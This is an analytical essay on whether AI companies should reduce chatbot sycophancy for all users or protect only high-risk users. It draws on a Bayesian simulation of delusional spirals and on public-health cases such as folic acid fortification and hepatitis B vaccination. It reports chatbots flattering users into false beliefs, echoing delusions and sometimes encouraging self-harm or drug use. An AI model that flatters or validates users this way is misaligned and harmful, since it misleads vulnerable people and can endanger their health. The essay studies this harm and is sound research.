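The participants came forward through a support group, the press and word of mouth, so the logs cannot show how common such cases are or whom they affect. Only four participants gave their age or sex, and the researchers had no official diagnoses. The most visible trait in the logs is very heavy use, which a company can easily measure. Dupré (2026), in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing*, also reports on a paper that links extensive chatbot use to severe outcomes, including suicide. But heavy use may be a symptom as much as a cause, because a person who believes they have made a historic discovery has good reason to keep talking about it.

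The most dangerous moments were a tiny part of what even these users wrote. In these logs, Moore and colleagues found only 69 messages in which a user expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

### Patients with and without earlier illness

Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that in clinical records from one large medical centre, 61% of the cases linked to AI involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. A system that relied on a history of psychosis to identify people at high risk would have missed these patients, although some may have had other diagnoses.

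These patients may not have been ordinary users even when they first used a chatbot. Some may have been about to fall ill anyway, and a person in the early stages of psychosis may turn to a chatbot because strange ideas have begun to trouble them. Whether 61% is high depends on what share of the centre's other psychosis patients were in a first episode.

Two other clinical reports that Moore and colleagues cite are harder to generalise from. Pierre and colleagues described one person's delusional experience with a chatbot. Olsen and colleagues reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A search of psychiatric notes finds only people already seeing a psychiatrist, so it makes the harm look more concentrated among the ill than it is.

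Press reports and support groups have the opposite bias, since a sudden collapse in a healthy person makes a better story. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. His medical history would not have identified him as high-risk, but his ketamine use or his chats might have. The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 broadly similar cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote. They also cite reporting that links serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

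### A model of a rational user

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a person needs any weakness at all to end up in such a spiral. They simulated an ideal Bayesian, a reasoner who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether something is true, for example that vaccines are safe. It is true, but she starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation has four steps:

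1. The user states an opinion, picked at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic, and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion the user has just stated, true or false. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it honestly.
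4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

By Bayes' rule, each report that favours the truth multiplies her odds on it by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts from even odds, she becomes over 99% sure of the falsehood once the reports against the truth outnumber those for it by 12. Chandra and colleagues call reaching this level of certainty a catastrophic delusional spiral.

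The danger comes from the link between the first and third steps. If *p* is the user's belief in the truth, the chance that the next report supports the truth is π*p* + 0.6(1 − π). With an honest chatbot (π = 0), this is always 0.6, so evidence for the truth builds up whatever she believes. With a sycophantic one, the chance falls as her belief in the truth falls, and it is close to 0.6(1 − π) when she is almost certain of the falsehood. If π is greater than one sixth, that is less than one half, so most of the reports she then hears support the falsehood.

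The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. With an honest chatbot, almost nobody spiralled. The rate of spiralling was already significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the chatbot always echoed the user and her first opinion determined the outcome.

They then tried two defences. The first was a chatbot that could not lie and could only choose which true evidence to report. Spirals became less common, but sycophancy still raised their rate. At least one of two true pieces of evidence will point away from the truth 64% of the time, so the chatbot can often find something true that supports a false belief. The second defence was to warn the user, who then estimated the chatbot's sycophancy as she went along. This cut the rate much further. Moderate sycophancy still did some damage, while extreme sycophancy did less because she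 soon noticed it. Even with both defences together, sycophancy raised the rate. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the lying one did, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than invention.

A simulation like this can prove that sycophancy is enough to produce confident false belief in someone who reasons perfectly, but it can't establish whether, or how often, real cases arise this way. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of information. She also starts out thinking the false claim is as likely as not, which might be realistic for a disputed medical question but not for the idea that the universe is fake. Chandra and colleagues chose the settings arbitrarily, and report that a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals rarer without changing the overall pattern. Psychiatrists also define a delusion partly by its resistance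 to contrary evidence, whereas an ideal Bayesian would abandon her false belief given enough evidence against it.

Still, the model has an implication for the choice between the two strategies that its makers do not draw. The simulated users are identical, with the same starting belief, reasoning ability and chatbot. By chance, some end up certain of the truth and others certain of the falsehood. The harm falls entirely on a minority whom no test before the conversation could have identified.

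### Who could have been flagged?

The evidence suggests that vulnerable users face a higher risk, but nobody has measured what share of seriously harmed users a company could have recognised in advance. To find out, researchers would need to record risk factors in a large sample of users, follow them over time, and count the serious harm among those with and without risk factors. Company records would not be enough, because only health records could show what happened to people after they logged off.

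How concentrated the severe harm is depends on who counts as high-risk. If the group means people with an earlier psychotic episode, the medical centre's figures imply that at most 39% of its cases came from that group. The figure comes from one hospital and covers only psychosis, but it suggests that protecting only people with a known history would miss much of the harm. If the group also includes anyone whose conversation has begun to look delusional, it would cover a much larger share of cases, because these spirals happen in the conversation. But by the time those signs appear, the harm may already have started, and the company will have less time to protect the user.

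## When does the arithmetic favour one strategy over the other?

A company that protects only a high-risk group can prevent, at most, the share of harm that arises within that group. How much of that harm it prevents depends on how many cases it spots in time and how well it protects the people involved. Together, these quantities give a simple test of which strategy would prevent more serious harm.

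### The break-even point

If a less sycophantic model cuts every user's risk of serious harm by the same fraction, *p*, it averts a fraction *p* of all cases, however they are spread among users.

The result of a high-risk strategy depends on three quantities:

- *c*, the concentration of cases in the high-risk group
- *s*, the sensitivity of detection, which here means the share of those cases that the company flags in time
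- *h*, the fraction by which protection cuts the risk of a flagged user

The strategy averts a share *c* × *s* × *h* of all cases. It therefore prevents more harm than the population strategy when

*c* × *s* × *h* > *p*, or equivalently *c* > *p* ÷ (*s* × *h*).

If *p* = 0.3, *s* = 0.7 and *h* = 0.6, the break-even concentration is 0.3 ÷ 0.42, or about 71%. If the high-risk group accounts for less of the harm than that, changing the model for everyone prevents more cases.

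Sometimes no degree of concentration is enough to favour the high-risk strategy. Even if every case arises in the high-risk group, a company that flags half of those cases and halves the risk for those it flags will avert only 25% of cases, which is less than 30%.

The product *c* × *s* is the share of all cases that the company flags in time. In the heart disease study that Rose described, the equivalent figure was 12%, so even a perfect treatment for the flagged men would have prevented only 12% of the heart attacks.

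### Two invented populations

The table applies these values of *p*, *s* and *h* to two invented populations of a million users. The populations differ only in how risky the assistant is for each group over a year.

| | Users | Risk, first population | Cases | Risk, second population | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 980,000 | 0.02% | 196 | 0.005% | 49 |
| Middle group | 19,000 | 0.5% | 95 | 0.2% | 38 |
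| High-risk group | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 40% | 400 |
| **All users** | 1,000,000 | | 391 | | 487 |
| Averted by population measure | | | 117 | | 146 |
| Averted by high-risk measure | | | 42 | | 168 |

In the first population, a user in the high-risk group is over 340 times as likely to be harmed as the average user outside it. Yet the group accounts for only 26% of cases, and the population measure averts almost three times as many cases as the high-risk measure. Rose's table of Down's syndrome births shows the same pattern. In the second population, the high-risk group accounts for 82% of cases, and the high-risk measure averts more.

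People tend to underestimate how extreme the risk in a small group must be before it dominates the total. If a group makes up a share *v* of users and each member faces *R* times the risk of everyone else, then

*c* = *vR* ÷ (1 − *v* + *vR*).

A group of one user in a thousand reaches the break-even point of 71% only if its members have about 2,500 times the risk of other users. The figure is about 250 times for a group of one in a hundred and 22.5 times for a group of one in ten. A company can therefore raise *c* by defining the high-risk group more broadly, but it then has many more people to protect. If it also covered the middle group in the first population equally well, it would avert 82 cases instead of 42. It would be protecting 20,000 people instead of 1,000, and would still prevent less harm than the population measure.

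The concentration of cases also depends on what the company knows. John asks whether an individual's risk is an independent quantity, as blood pressure is. A risk of 0.02% in the low-risk group might mean that everyone in it faces the same small risk, or that a few hundred people face a large one and the company cannot tell who they are. Better information would raise *c* only in the second case.

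This comparison counts only benefits. If the new model caused serious harm to even one user in 13,000, perhaps by rejecting something true and urgent, it would lose its whole advantage in the first population. Zulman, Vijan and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion about heart disease, where even slight side effects made targeting the better strategy. The table also omits a drawback of the high-risk measure, the number of people the company would flag by mistake.

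### If some users respond less

Using a single value of *p* means assuming that the new model helps everyone in proportion to their risk. Vulnerable users might gain less, because someone convinced of a conspiracy may keep pressing until the assistant gives in, or switch to a more agreeable product. They might also gain more, if sycophancy causes most of its harm by reinforcing beliefs that were already unstable.

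How high-risk users respond to the population measure hardly matters in the first population. Even if they gained nothing, the measure would avert 87 cases among everyone else, against 42 for the high-risk measure. In the second population, the population measure would avert only 86 cases instead of 146 if high-risk users benefited half as much as others. But if their risk fell by about 36% rather than 30%, it would avert more cases than the high-risk measure. When harm is highly concentrated, the choice can depend on how a thousand people respond, which an average across all users would not reveal.

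Uneven responses also affect who benefits. In *Efficiency or equity?*, Platt, Keyes and Galea (2017) used data from a US national health survey to simulate two population measures and two high-risk measures for reducing smoking. Each pair had one measure for primary prevention, which generally means acting before a problem begins, and one for secondary prevention, which means acting afterwards. They estimated the effects on systolic blood pressure, the share of people with hypertension, and the gap in blood pressure between richer and poorer people.

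The effect of the population strategy depended a good deal on which measure was chosen. The secondary population measure lowered average blood pressure more than any of the other three measures, while the primary one had little effect. Both high-risk measures substantially reduced hypertension, as did the secondary population measure.

The secondary population measure also reduced the standard deviation of blood pressure the most, so readings became less spread out as well as lower on average. This is better than the uniform shift in the distribution that Rose described, because it suggests that people with the highest readings benefited more than the average person.

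The high-risk measures had a larger effect among people on low incomes and narrowed the gap between income groups the most, while the population measures had a larger effect among people on high incomes. *Efficiency or equity?* concludes that the choice between efficiency and equity is partly "a matter of values". This finding about income does not carry over directly to assistants, where the relevant divide may be between isolated users and those with friends to consult. But it is a reason to check who benefits from a new model as well as how many people do.

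### Using both, and weighing different harms

A company can also do both. If protection cuts a flagged user's remaining risk by the same 60% after the model has changed, the two measures together avert a share

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × *s* × *h*.

On this calculation, the two measures together prevent about 147 cases in the first population and 264 in the second. These figures are lower than the sums of the separate results because the same case cannot be prevented twice. The overlap may be larger if the company protects flagged users by moving them to a less sycophantic model, since the move helps less once the ordinary model has also become less sycophantic. If flagged users got only the 60% reduction and everyone else got 30%, the combined totals would be 138 and 230. Either way, both measures together prevent more cases than the better one alone, though in the first population the high-risk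 measure prevents only 21 to 29 additional cases. In *Cardiovascular screening to reduce the burden from cardiovascular disease*, a simulation of policy options, combining a population-wide measure with concentrated screening was likewise by far the most effective and equitable choice.

Counting mild harms can also change the result. Suppose that 10,000 users a year in the second population also suffer a mild harm, such as a needless falling-out with a friend, and that these harms are spread evenly. The population measure would prevent 3,000 of them and the high-risk measure about four. The high-risk measure still prevents 22 more severe cases, so it does more good overall only if one severe case counts for more than about 137 falling-outs. Most people would probably accept that weighting if the severe cases are suicides, but many would not if they are periods of confusion that pass within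 a week.

Some people would also give extra weight to those in most danger, even when the harm is the same. John notes that many commentators found it obvious that COVID-19 vaccination should target the vulnerable, although it was far from obvious that this would reduce illness and death the most. In the first population, the high-risk measure prevents 12 more cases than the population measure within the high-risk group, but 87 fewer outside it. Anyone who prefers it would have to value preventing a case in the high-risk group more than seven times as highly as preventing the same harm to someone else, which is hard to defend to the 87 people who would be hurt just as badly.

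### The curve from exposure to risk

So far, the value of *p* has been assumed. In practice, a company can only reduce how much sycophancy people encounter. How much this reduces harm depends on how risk rises with exposure, which epidemiologists call a dose-response curve.

Three hypothetical users receive 5, 12 and 40 sycophantic replies a day, and a new model cuts each number by 30%. The table shows how far each user's risk would fall under four invented curves.

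| How risk depends on exposure | 5 replies a day | 12 replies a day | 40 replies a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: risk is proportional to exposure | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Steepening: risk is proportional to the square of exposure | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Threshold: no risk up to 10 replies, the same risk above it | No risk to begin with | 100% | 0% |
| Threshold, then rising: risk is proportional to replies beyond 10 | No risk to begin with | 100% | 40% |

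If harm rises in proportion to exposure, a 30% cut in sycophancy reduces harm by 30%, for the heaviest users as for everyone else. If harm rises more steeply as exposure grows, the same cut prevents a larger share of harm, and the heaviest users get most of the absolute reduction. If harm depends on crossing a threshold, the same cut may not help them. Someone who goes from 40 sycophantic replies to 28 is still well above the threshold, so a company would have to cut sycophancy much further or identify these users individually.

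A steepening curve favours the high-risk strategy as well as the population strategy, because it also concentrates harm among the most exposed users. The user with 40 replies has 8 times the risk of the user with 5 if the curve is straight, but 64 times the risk if risk rises with the square of exposure. Steepness therefore raises both *p* and *c*, and the balance between the strategies depends on how many people are at each level of exposure.

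Another plausible shape is an S, which is nearly flat at low exposure, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. Ahern, Jones and colleagues (2008) used such a curve to simulate the costs and benefits of Rose's two strategies. Targeted treatment gave better value when it covered people at or above the steepest point of the curve, presumably because a given reduction in exposure lowers risk most there. Population measures gave better value when they had a large effect on the risk factor, and both strategies gave better value when they cost less.

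The best evidence of a dose-response relationship between sycophancy and its effects on people concerns everyday decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model rate how much the assistant flattered participants and how much it agreed with them in each of 30 tasks. In tasks with higher ratings, chatting did more to push people with opposite leanings apart, or less to bring them together. This suggests that more sycophancy has a larger effect, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and none of them could show how the risk of a delusion rises with sycophancy.

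The only curve for severe harm comes from the simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which π is the chance that a reply is sycophantic. For users who trust the chatbot, the equations imply a kind of threshold at π = 1/6, which the researchers do not discuss. Below this threshold, all of these users recover from the false belief if the conversation is long enough, while above it some can remain convinced for good.

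Where real assistants lie on this curve depends on the measure. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues (2025) that puts π at 50 to 70% for a range of leading models. A 30% cut would lower π from 60% to 42%, which would make spirals rarer but is still far above one sixth. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, however, none of the closed commercial models switched sides in more than 17.5% of cases, which is close to one sixth. Neither test was designed to measure π in a long conversation with a troubled user, and their results differ widely, so the starting value of π is still largely unknown.

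Among simulated users who know that the chatbot may flatter them, the rate of spirals rises with π at first but falls from π = 0.6 upwards. A company that made a highly sycophantic chatbot moderately sycophantic might therefore make spirals more common among these users. Real users may be less alert, but the result is a reason not to assume that every reduction in sycophancy reduces harm.

### Which of these quantities are known?

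Nobody appears to have measured *p*, *c*, *s* or *h* for serious harm from sycophancy. The closest figures for *c* and *s* come from Sharma and colleagues, who found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. With the values of *p*, *s* and *h* used in the examples, protecting only those conversations would do better than the population measure if each was about 750 times as likely to lead to serious harm as any other, a ratio the study does not report.

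Its data may also exaggerate the link between vulnerability and risk, because the same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion from the same transcript. A conversation full of delusions could lead the model to rate the user as vulnerable even if nothing had seemed wrong at the start. Such a user would count towards *c*, although the company could not have recognised them in advance.

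The study's test of its first filter, a small model that discards irrelevant conversations, provides some evidence about *s*. The filter discarded 78% of a sample of 5,000 conversations but kept about 88% of those that the stronger model rated as having moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. That sensitivity is encouraging, but it measures agreement with another model about finished conversations. A protective system has to flag people before the harm occurs, when less information is available.

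Companies have come closer to measuring *p*, but they count replies rather than injuries. OpenAI estimated that it cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80%, but this figure would equal *p* only if harm were proportional to the number of such replies. To estimate *h*, researchers would have to compare flagged users who received protection with similar users who did not.

A company could measure *p* directly by giving two randomly chosen groups different models and counting the serious harm in each. At the rate in the first invented population, it would need about 380,000 users in each group for a year to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 30% reduction. ChatGPT has more than a thousand times as many users as that trial would need. Finding out, with users' consent, whether they had been seriously harmed would be much harder than finding enough users.

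## Where did population strategies win in public health?

Nobody has measured the break-even quantities for sycophancy, but governments and doctors have tried both strategies on other problems. Folic acid fortification and universal hepatitis B vaccination are the clearest successes for the population-wide strategy. The evidence for salt reduction and for suicide prevention in schools is weaker, and minimum alcohol pricing in Scotland had mixed results for the people at greatest risk.

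### Folic acid in flour

Neural tube defects, such as spina bifida, are malformations of the brain and spine that arise in the first four weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. *Prevention of Neural Tube Defects in Europe* describes a 1991 trial in women who had already had an affected pregnancy. Taking 4 mg of folic acid, a B vitamin, each day before conception cut their risk of another by about 72%.

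Health authorities at first mostly advised women to take supplements. *International retrospective cohort study of neural tube defects* (Botto, Lisi and colleagues, 2005) examined more than 13 million births in Europe and Israel between 1988 and 1998 and found no detectable improvement after the advice. In most areas the rate of these defects stayed flat, and where it fell, it had already been falling at a similar pace. The most likely reason is that few women took the pills. About 10% did so in Norway in 1998 and 6% in Italy in 2002. About half of pregnancies are also unplanned, so advice to women planning a pregnancy misses many of the women it is meant to help.

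In Canada, experts recommended folic acid supplements in the early 1990s, but the rate of neural tube defects did not change significantly between 1993 and 1997. Millers began adding folic acid to flour in 1997, and in November 1998 the government made folic acid compulsory in white flour, enriched pasta and cornmeal. De Wals, Tairou and colleagues (2007), in *Reduction in Neural-Tube Defects after Folic Acid Fortification in Canada*, counted cases among 1.9 million births in seven provinces, including stillbirths and terminated pregnancies. The rate fell from 1.58 to 0.86 per 1,000 births, a drop of 46%.

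Flour gave women a much smaller dose than the pills in the 1991 trial, but it reached far more of them. In a Quebec survey from 1997–98, 27.5% of pregnant women had taken vitamin supplements before conception. Even if they all did so because of the advice, and the pills cut their risk by 72%, the advice would have prevented only about a fifth of cases.

The timing makes it unlikely that the fall was a coincidence. The rate was flat for five years, fell as folate levels in people's blood rose, and then levelled off. But before-and-after comparisons can mislead, because other things change too. In Newfoundland, vitamin B12 levels also rose slightly, which the flour would not have caused, so better diets or more supplements may have contributed to the fall there.

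The provinces with the highest rates gained the most:

| Province | Cases per 1,000 births before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 4.56 | 0.76 | 83% |
| Nova Scotia | 2.72 | 1.26 | 54% |
| Quebec | 1.77 | 0.97 | 45% |
| Manitoba | 1.54 | 0.93 | 39% |
| Alberta | 1.12 | 0.67 | 40% |

The differences between provinces almost disappeared, whereas a uniform cut of 46% would have left Newfoundland's rate at about four times Alberta's. De Wals and colleagues assumed that folic acid cannot push the rate below about 0.6 per 1,000, which would explain why the rate fell more in provinces that started far above that level.

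Adding a vitamin to flour is the kind of mass prevention for which Rose demanded evidence of safety. The main worry was that extra folic acid could hide the anaemia that alerts doctors to vitamin B12 deficiency, which mostly affects older people and can damage the nerves. Canada therefore kept the dose low to protect people who had nothing to gain from the folic acid, which reduced the benefit for pregnant women.

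A low dose also means that women still need folic acid supplements before pregnancy. Fortification of non-wholemeal wheat flour becomes mandatory in the UK in December 2026, and Schoenaker, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Falling Use of Preconception Folic Acid Supplements and Neural Tube Defect Prevention* that women may wrongly conclude they no longer need supplements. The share of women in England who took them before pregnancy had already fallen from 26% in 2020/21 to below 20% in 2024/25.

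The folic acid advice was not strictly a high-risk strategy, because nobody screened women to find those most likely to have an affected pregnancy. The case is a comparison between prevention that depends on individual effort and prevention that does not. Hepatitis B is a more direct test of targeting.

### Hepatitis B vaccination in the United States

The hepatitis B virus attacks the liver and spreads through blood, through sex and from mother to child at birth. After the first vaccine was licensed in 1981, American health authorities recommended it for people with known risk factors, such as drug injectors, health workers and men who had sex with men. This was a high-risk strategy with a very effective vaccine, since three doses produced a protective response in more than 90% of healthy adults.

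Vaccinating high-risk groups against hepatitis B still failed to control the disease. Reported acute cases rose by 37% between 1979 and 1989, according to CDC's *Hepatitis B Virus* (1991), in which the government's vaccine advisers explained why they were changing strategy. Many people caught the virus before anyone could vaccinate them. Programmes for drug injectors failed to persuade them to return for all three doses, and doctors often did not recognise which patients were at risk. Vaccination seemed to cut the disease substantially among health workers, but they accounted for too few infections to affect the national total much.

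More than a third of patients had no readily identifiable risk factor, so the programme could not have prevented their cases even if it had found and fully protected everyone who had one. If it had reached half of the people with such a risk factor in time, it would have prevented less than a third of all cases.

Targeting high-risk newborns also missed many cases. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2026), the authorities recommended vaccinating babies whose mothers had tested positive in 1982, and added babies from the ethnic groups at highest risk in 1988. Neither step significantly changed the rate of infection. About 30,000 children under ten had caught the virus, only half of them from their mothers, so testing mothers could not have identified the rest.

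In 1991 the advisers recommended vaccinating all infants against hepatitis B, and infections among children later fell by 99%. Universal vaccination was not solely responsible, because by then doctors were also supposed to test every pregnant woman. The CDC estimated that this would identify 22,000 infected mothers a year and prevent at least 6,000 chronic infections. The babies of infected mothers received antibodies as well as the vaccine. The successful policy therefore combined a population strategy with a high-risk one, and the high-risk part relied on screening all pregnant women because selective screening had missed many infected mothers.

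One targeted programme that did succeed was the vaccination of Alaska Natives, who had high rates of childhood hepatitis B infection. It began in late 1982 and reduced acute hepatitis B among them by over 99%. Health workers could offer the vaccine to a whole community that was easy to identify, so they did not have to work out which individuals were at risk.

In December 2025 the US vaccine advisory committee voted 8 to 3 to let individual parents decide on the birth dose when the mother tests negative for hepatitis B, as CDC's *ACIP Recommends Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Vaccine for Infants* (2025) reports. A federal court put the vote on hold in March 2026. Researchers have since modelled the effects on 3.6 million babies over 20 years. In the model, described in ABC News' *Changes to hepatitis B vaccine recommendations could leave millions of children vulnerable*,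 delaying the first dose to two months raised chronic infections by 19%, and leaving the choice to parents and doctors raised them by 83%. Under the second policy, 1.8 million of these children would still lack protection at age 20, compared with 232,000 under universal vaccination at birth.

Parents had become less likely to have their newborns vaccinated even before the vote. Masters (2026), in *Why Hepatitis B Birth Dose Rates Are Falling*, reports that 79.8% of newborns got the vaccine within a day of birth in 2022, but that only 65.6% did so by June 2026, with the decline starting in mid-2023. She blames confusion and mistrust, and calls vaccines "a victim of their own success", because parents no longer see the disease. This is Rose's prevention paradox, and it affects any population measure that people can refuse.

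The comparison between vaccination and reducing sycophancy is limited because vaccinating one child also protects others from infection, which adds to the benefit of reaching everyone. A less sycophantic assistant might spare a user's family some trouble, but there is no reason to expect its benefits to multiply in a similar way.

### Salt in British food

Most people in Britain eat more salt than the recommended 6 g a day, much of it in bread and other processed food. In 2003 the government began asking manufacturers to use less salt and advising the public to eat less. It set voluntary targets for each type of food. Over seven or eight years, manufacturers gradually cut the salt in many products by 20 to 40% and reported no loss of sales.

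Average salt intake in England fell by 15% between 2003 and 2011, from 9.5 g a day to 8.1 g. Researchers measured this from the sodium in people's urine over 24 hours, which is more reliable than asking them what they ate. Over the same period, deaths from stroke and heart disease fell by about 40%, and average blood pressure fell by 3 mm Hg systolic (during heartbeats) and 1.4 mm Hg diastolic (between heartbeats).

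How much of this was due to salt is disputed. Feng He and colleagues, who published the analysis in 2014, argued that the salt programme was probably an important cause. FoodNavigator's *UK salt reduction effort has lowered blood pressure and saved lives* reports that they acknowledged other possible causes, including better treatment of high blood pressure and people eating more fruit and vegetables. To exclude the effect of treatment, they looked at people who took no blood pressure drugs and found that their blood pressure fell by 2.7/1.1 mm Hg. But Consultant360 notes that nobody had measured how much salt those people ate. The Science Media Centre (2014), which checks health stories for journalists, concluded that the paper offered no new evidence that cutting salt across the population controls stroke and heart disease.

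The programme cannot have caused most of the fall in deaths. Rose's Framingham estimate, scaled down to a drop of 3 mm Hg, implies about 9% fewer deaths attributable to blood pressure, and lower salt intake caused only part of that drop.

There is better evidence that the programme changed what people ate, although how it did so is uncertain. In 2021, *Contribution of reformulation, product renewal, and changes in consumer behavior* described the reasons for the fall in intake as "not yet fully understood", since the campaign had targeted shoppers as well as manufacturers. Intake then rose between 2014 and 2018. Graham MacGregor, one of the researchers who reported the rise, argued in a statement from Queen Mary University of London that the government should tell the food industry what to do rather than the other way round. If he is right, a voluntary programme lasts only while someone keeps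 pressure on the industry.

A company that counts sycophantic replies, rather than the people harmed by them, will end up with similar evidence.

### Suicide prevention in European schools

None of these cases involved assigning people at random to one strategy or the other. The Saving and Empowering Young Lives in Europe trial (SEYLE) did so for whole schools, with about 11,000 pupils, most of them aged 14 or 15. Schools received one of four programmes, which *Suicide prevention for youth* describes:

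- Youth Aware of Mental Health gave every pupil lectures, role-play sessions and a booklet about mental health.
- ProfScreen used questionnaires to look for pupils at high risk, whom professionals then assessed and referred for treatment if necessary.
- Question, Persuade and Refer trained school staff to notice pupils at risk and direct them to help.
- The control schools received little more than posters.

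Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015) reported the results in *School-based suicide prevention programmes*. After three months, no programme differed significantly from the control. Over the first year, 0.70% of pupils in the universal programme attempted suicide, compared with 1.51% in the control schools. The adjusted odds of an attempt were 55% lower in the universal programme. Neither screening nor staff training had a statistically significant effect.

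There was about one fewer suicide attempt for every 123 pupils who took the universal programme, so the other 122 got no benefit of this kind from the lessons. Nobody could have identified the pupil who would benefit before the trial, because suicide attempts are very hard to predict.

The result is weaker evidence against screening than it seems. It rests on 14 attempts in one group and 34 in the other, all reported by the pupils, and the statistical uncertainty is large. The researchers compared each programme only with the control, so a significant effect for one programme and a non-significant effect for another do not show that the first was better.

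The analysis also excluded pupils who, when the trial began, had ever attempted suicide or had recently had severe suicidal thoughts. This was reasonable for a study of new cases, but a high-risk strategy is most likely to find these pupils and has most reason to protect them. The trial therefore shows that a universal programme can prevent suicide attempts among pupils who are not already in obvious danger, but it provides much less evidence about pupils who are.

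Later research has not settled the matter. McGillivray, Shand and colleagues (2021), in *The Youth Aware of Mental Health program in Australian Secondary Schools*, followed pupils for six months after the same lessons, but had no comparison group. A trial of mindfulness lessons has also shown that not every universal programme works in schools.

### Minimum alcohol pricing in Scotland

Since May 2018, Scotland has barred shops and bars from selling alcohol below a minimum price, initially £0.50 per unit (10 ml of pure alcohol). The rule applies to everyone, but it mainly affects the cheapest drinks, which the heaviest drinkers tend to buy. It is therefore a population measure with its greatest effect on the people at highest risk, much as retraining an assistant on its most sycophantic topics would be.

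Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, compared monthly figures in Scotland with those in England, which had no minimum price. Over 32 months, deaths wholly due to alcohol in Scotland were 13.4% lower than they would have been without the minimum price, or about 156 fewer a year. Hospital admissions were 4.1% lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

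Alcohol sales had fallen by only about 3%. Other studies found that households that had bought the most alcohol made the largest cuts, while those that had bought little hardly changed their purchases. A small fall in average exposure can prevent a much larger share of deaths if most of the fall is among the people at greatest risk.

The results for people dependent on alcohol were less consistent. Deaths from alcohol dependence syndrome fell by 23.0%, more than alcohol deaths overall, but hospital admissions for it rose by 7.2%. Admissions may have risen because people could no longer afford to drink as before, or because more of them received treatment in time, but the figures don't show which. A 2022 evaluation for Public Health Scotland found no clear evidence that dependent drinkers drank less after the change, and found that some went short of food or fell behind on bills so that they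 could buy alcohol.

So a measure can save lives among heavy drinkers overall but do little for those who can't respond to it, or even make their lives harder. Similarly, a user already convinced of a delusion might gain little from a less sycophantic model and need a different kind of help.

Inflation also erodes the effect of a fixed minimum price, as Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol*, so the price has to be raised over time. Scotland raised its minimum to £0.65 per unit in September 2024.

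### Do population measures widen inequality?

Katherine Frohlich and Louise Potvin argued in *The Inequality Paradox* (2008) that Rose's population strategy may improve average health while widening the gap between social groups. People with more money, education and time are often the first to act on a health message and gain the most from it. Frohlich and Potvin therefore wanted additional measures for groups whose social position exposes them to many risks at once.

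McLaren, McIntyre and Kirkpatrick (2010) replied in *Rose's population strategy of prevention need not increase social inequalities in health*. They distinguished between agentic measures, which rely on individuals to change their own behaviour, and structural measures, which change the conditions in which people live. An advertising campaign about diet is agentic, while changing the recipe for bread is structural. They argued that it is mainly agentic measures that risk increasing inequality, and that Rose's own idea was closer to structural change.

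Most of the evidence from these cases supports population strategies. Use of folic acid supplements tends to follow income and education, but fortified flour almost eliminated the differences between Canadian provinces. Minimum pricing reduced alcohol deaths in the most deprived 40% of Scottish areas, with no clear change elsewhere. That narrowed a wide gap, since the death rate had been more than five times as high in the most deprived areas as in the least deprived.

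However, structural measures do not always narrow gaps. Millett, Laverty and colleagues (2012) found in *Impacts of a National Strategy to Reduce Population Salt Intake in England* that intake fell by similar amounts in different groups between 2003 and 2007, so people in lower social classes still ate more salt than others in 2007. A structural measure can even widen a gap if it misses some groups. The British plan to add folic acid to flour covers only non-wholemeal wheat flour, and Schoenaker and colleagues warn that it will do less for communities whose staple foods use other grains or imported flour.

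Changing an assistant's model is a structural measure, because users do not have to do anything. By McLaren and colleagues' argument, it should be less likely to widen inequality than a warning label or a setting that users have to find. The flour example suggests that it might still widen inequality if a company trained and tested the new model mainly in English, or improved only the paid version, because some users would be left with the old level of sycophancy. People who mostly use another company's product would also see no improvement.

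### What the successes had in common

In the food and alcohol cases, fairly few suppliers controlled an exposure shared by a large population. Canadian women ate flour from the same milling industry, so the mills could protect them without knowing who was pregnant. British manufacturers could remove salt from bread without asking shoppers to change what they bought. Hepatitis B and the school trial fit this pattern less well, because nobody removed a harmful product. In those cases, a clinic or classroom was a way to reach nearly everyone, including people who would never have asked for help.

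The AI assistant industry is more like flour milling. A few companies supply most users, and each can change its model centrally. But they compete for customers, as bread makers do. British manufacturers reduced salt gradually and under common targets, which gave customers little reason to switch to a saltier brand. If one AI company reduced flattery suddenly and without the others, it might lose users to more flattering assistants.

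The other shared condition was that nobody could reliably identify the people who would be harmed. Many women with affected pregnancies had no warning sign, and more than a third of hepatitis B patients had no obvious risk factor. Heavy drinkers are easier to recognise than either group, but minimum pricing still reached many of them more simply than a doctor could, because it acted on the products they bought. Targeting worked well where a high-risk group was easy to recognise and reach, as in Alaska.

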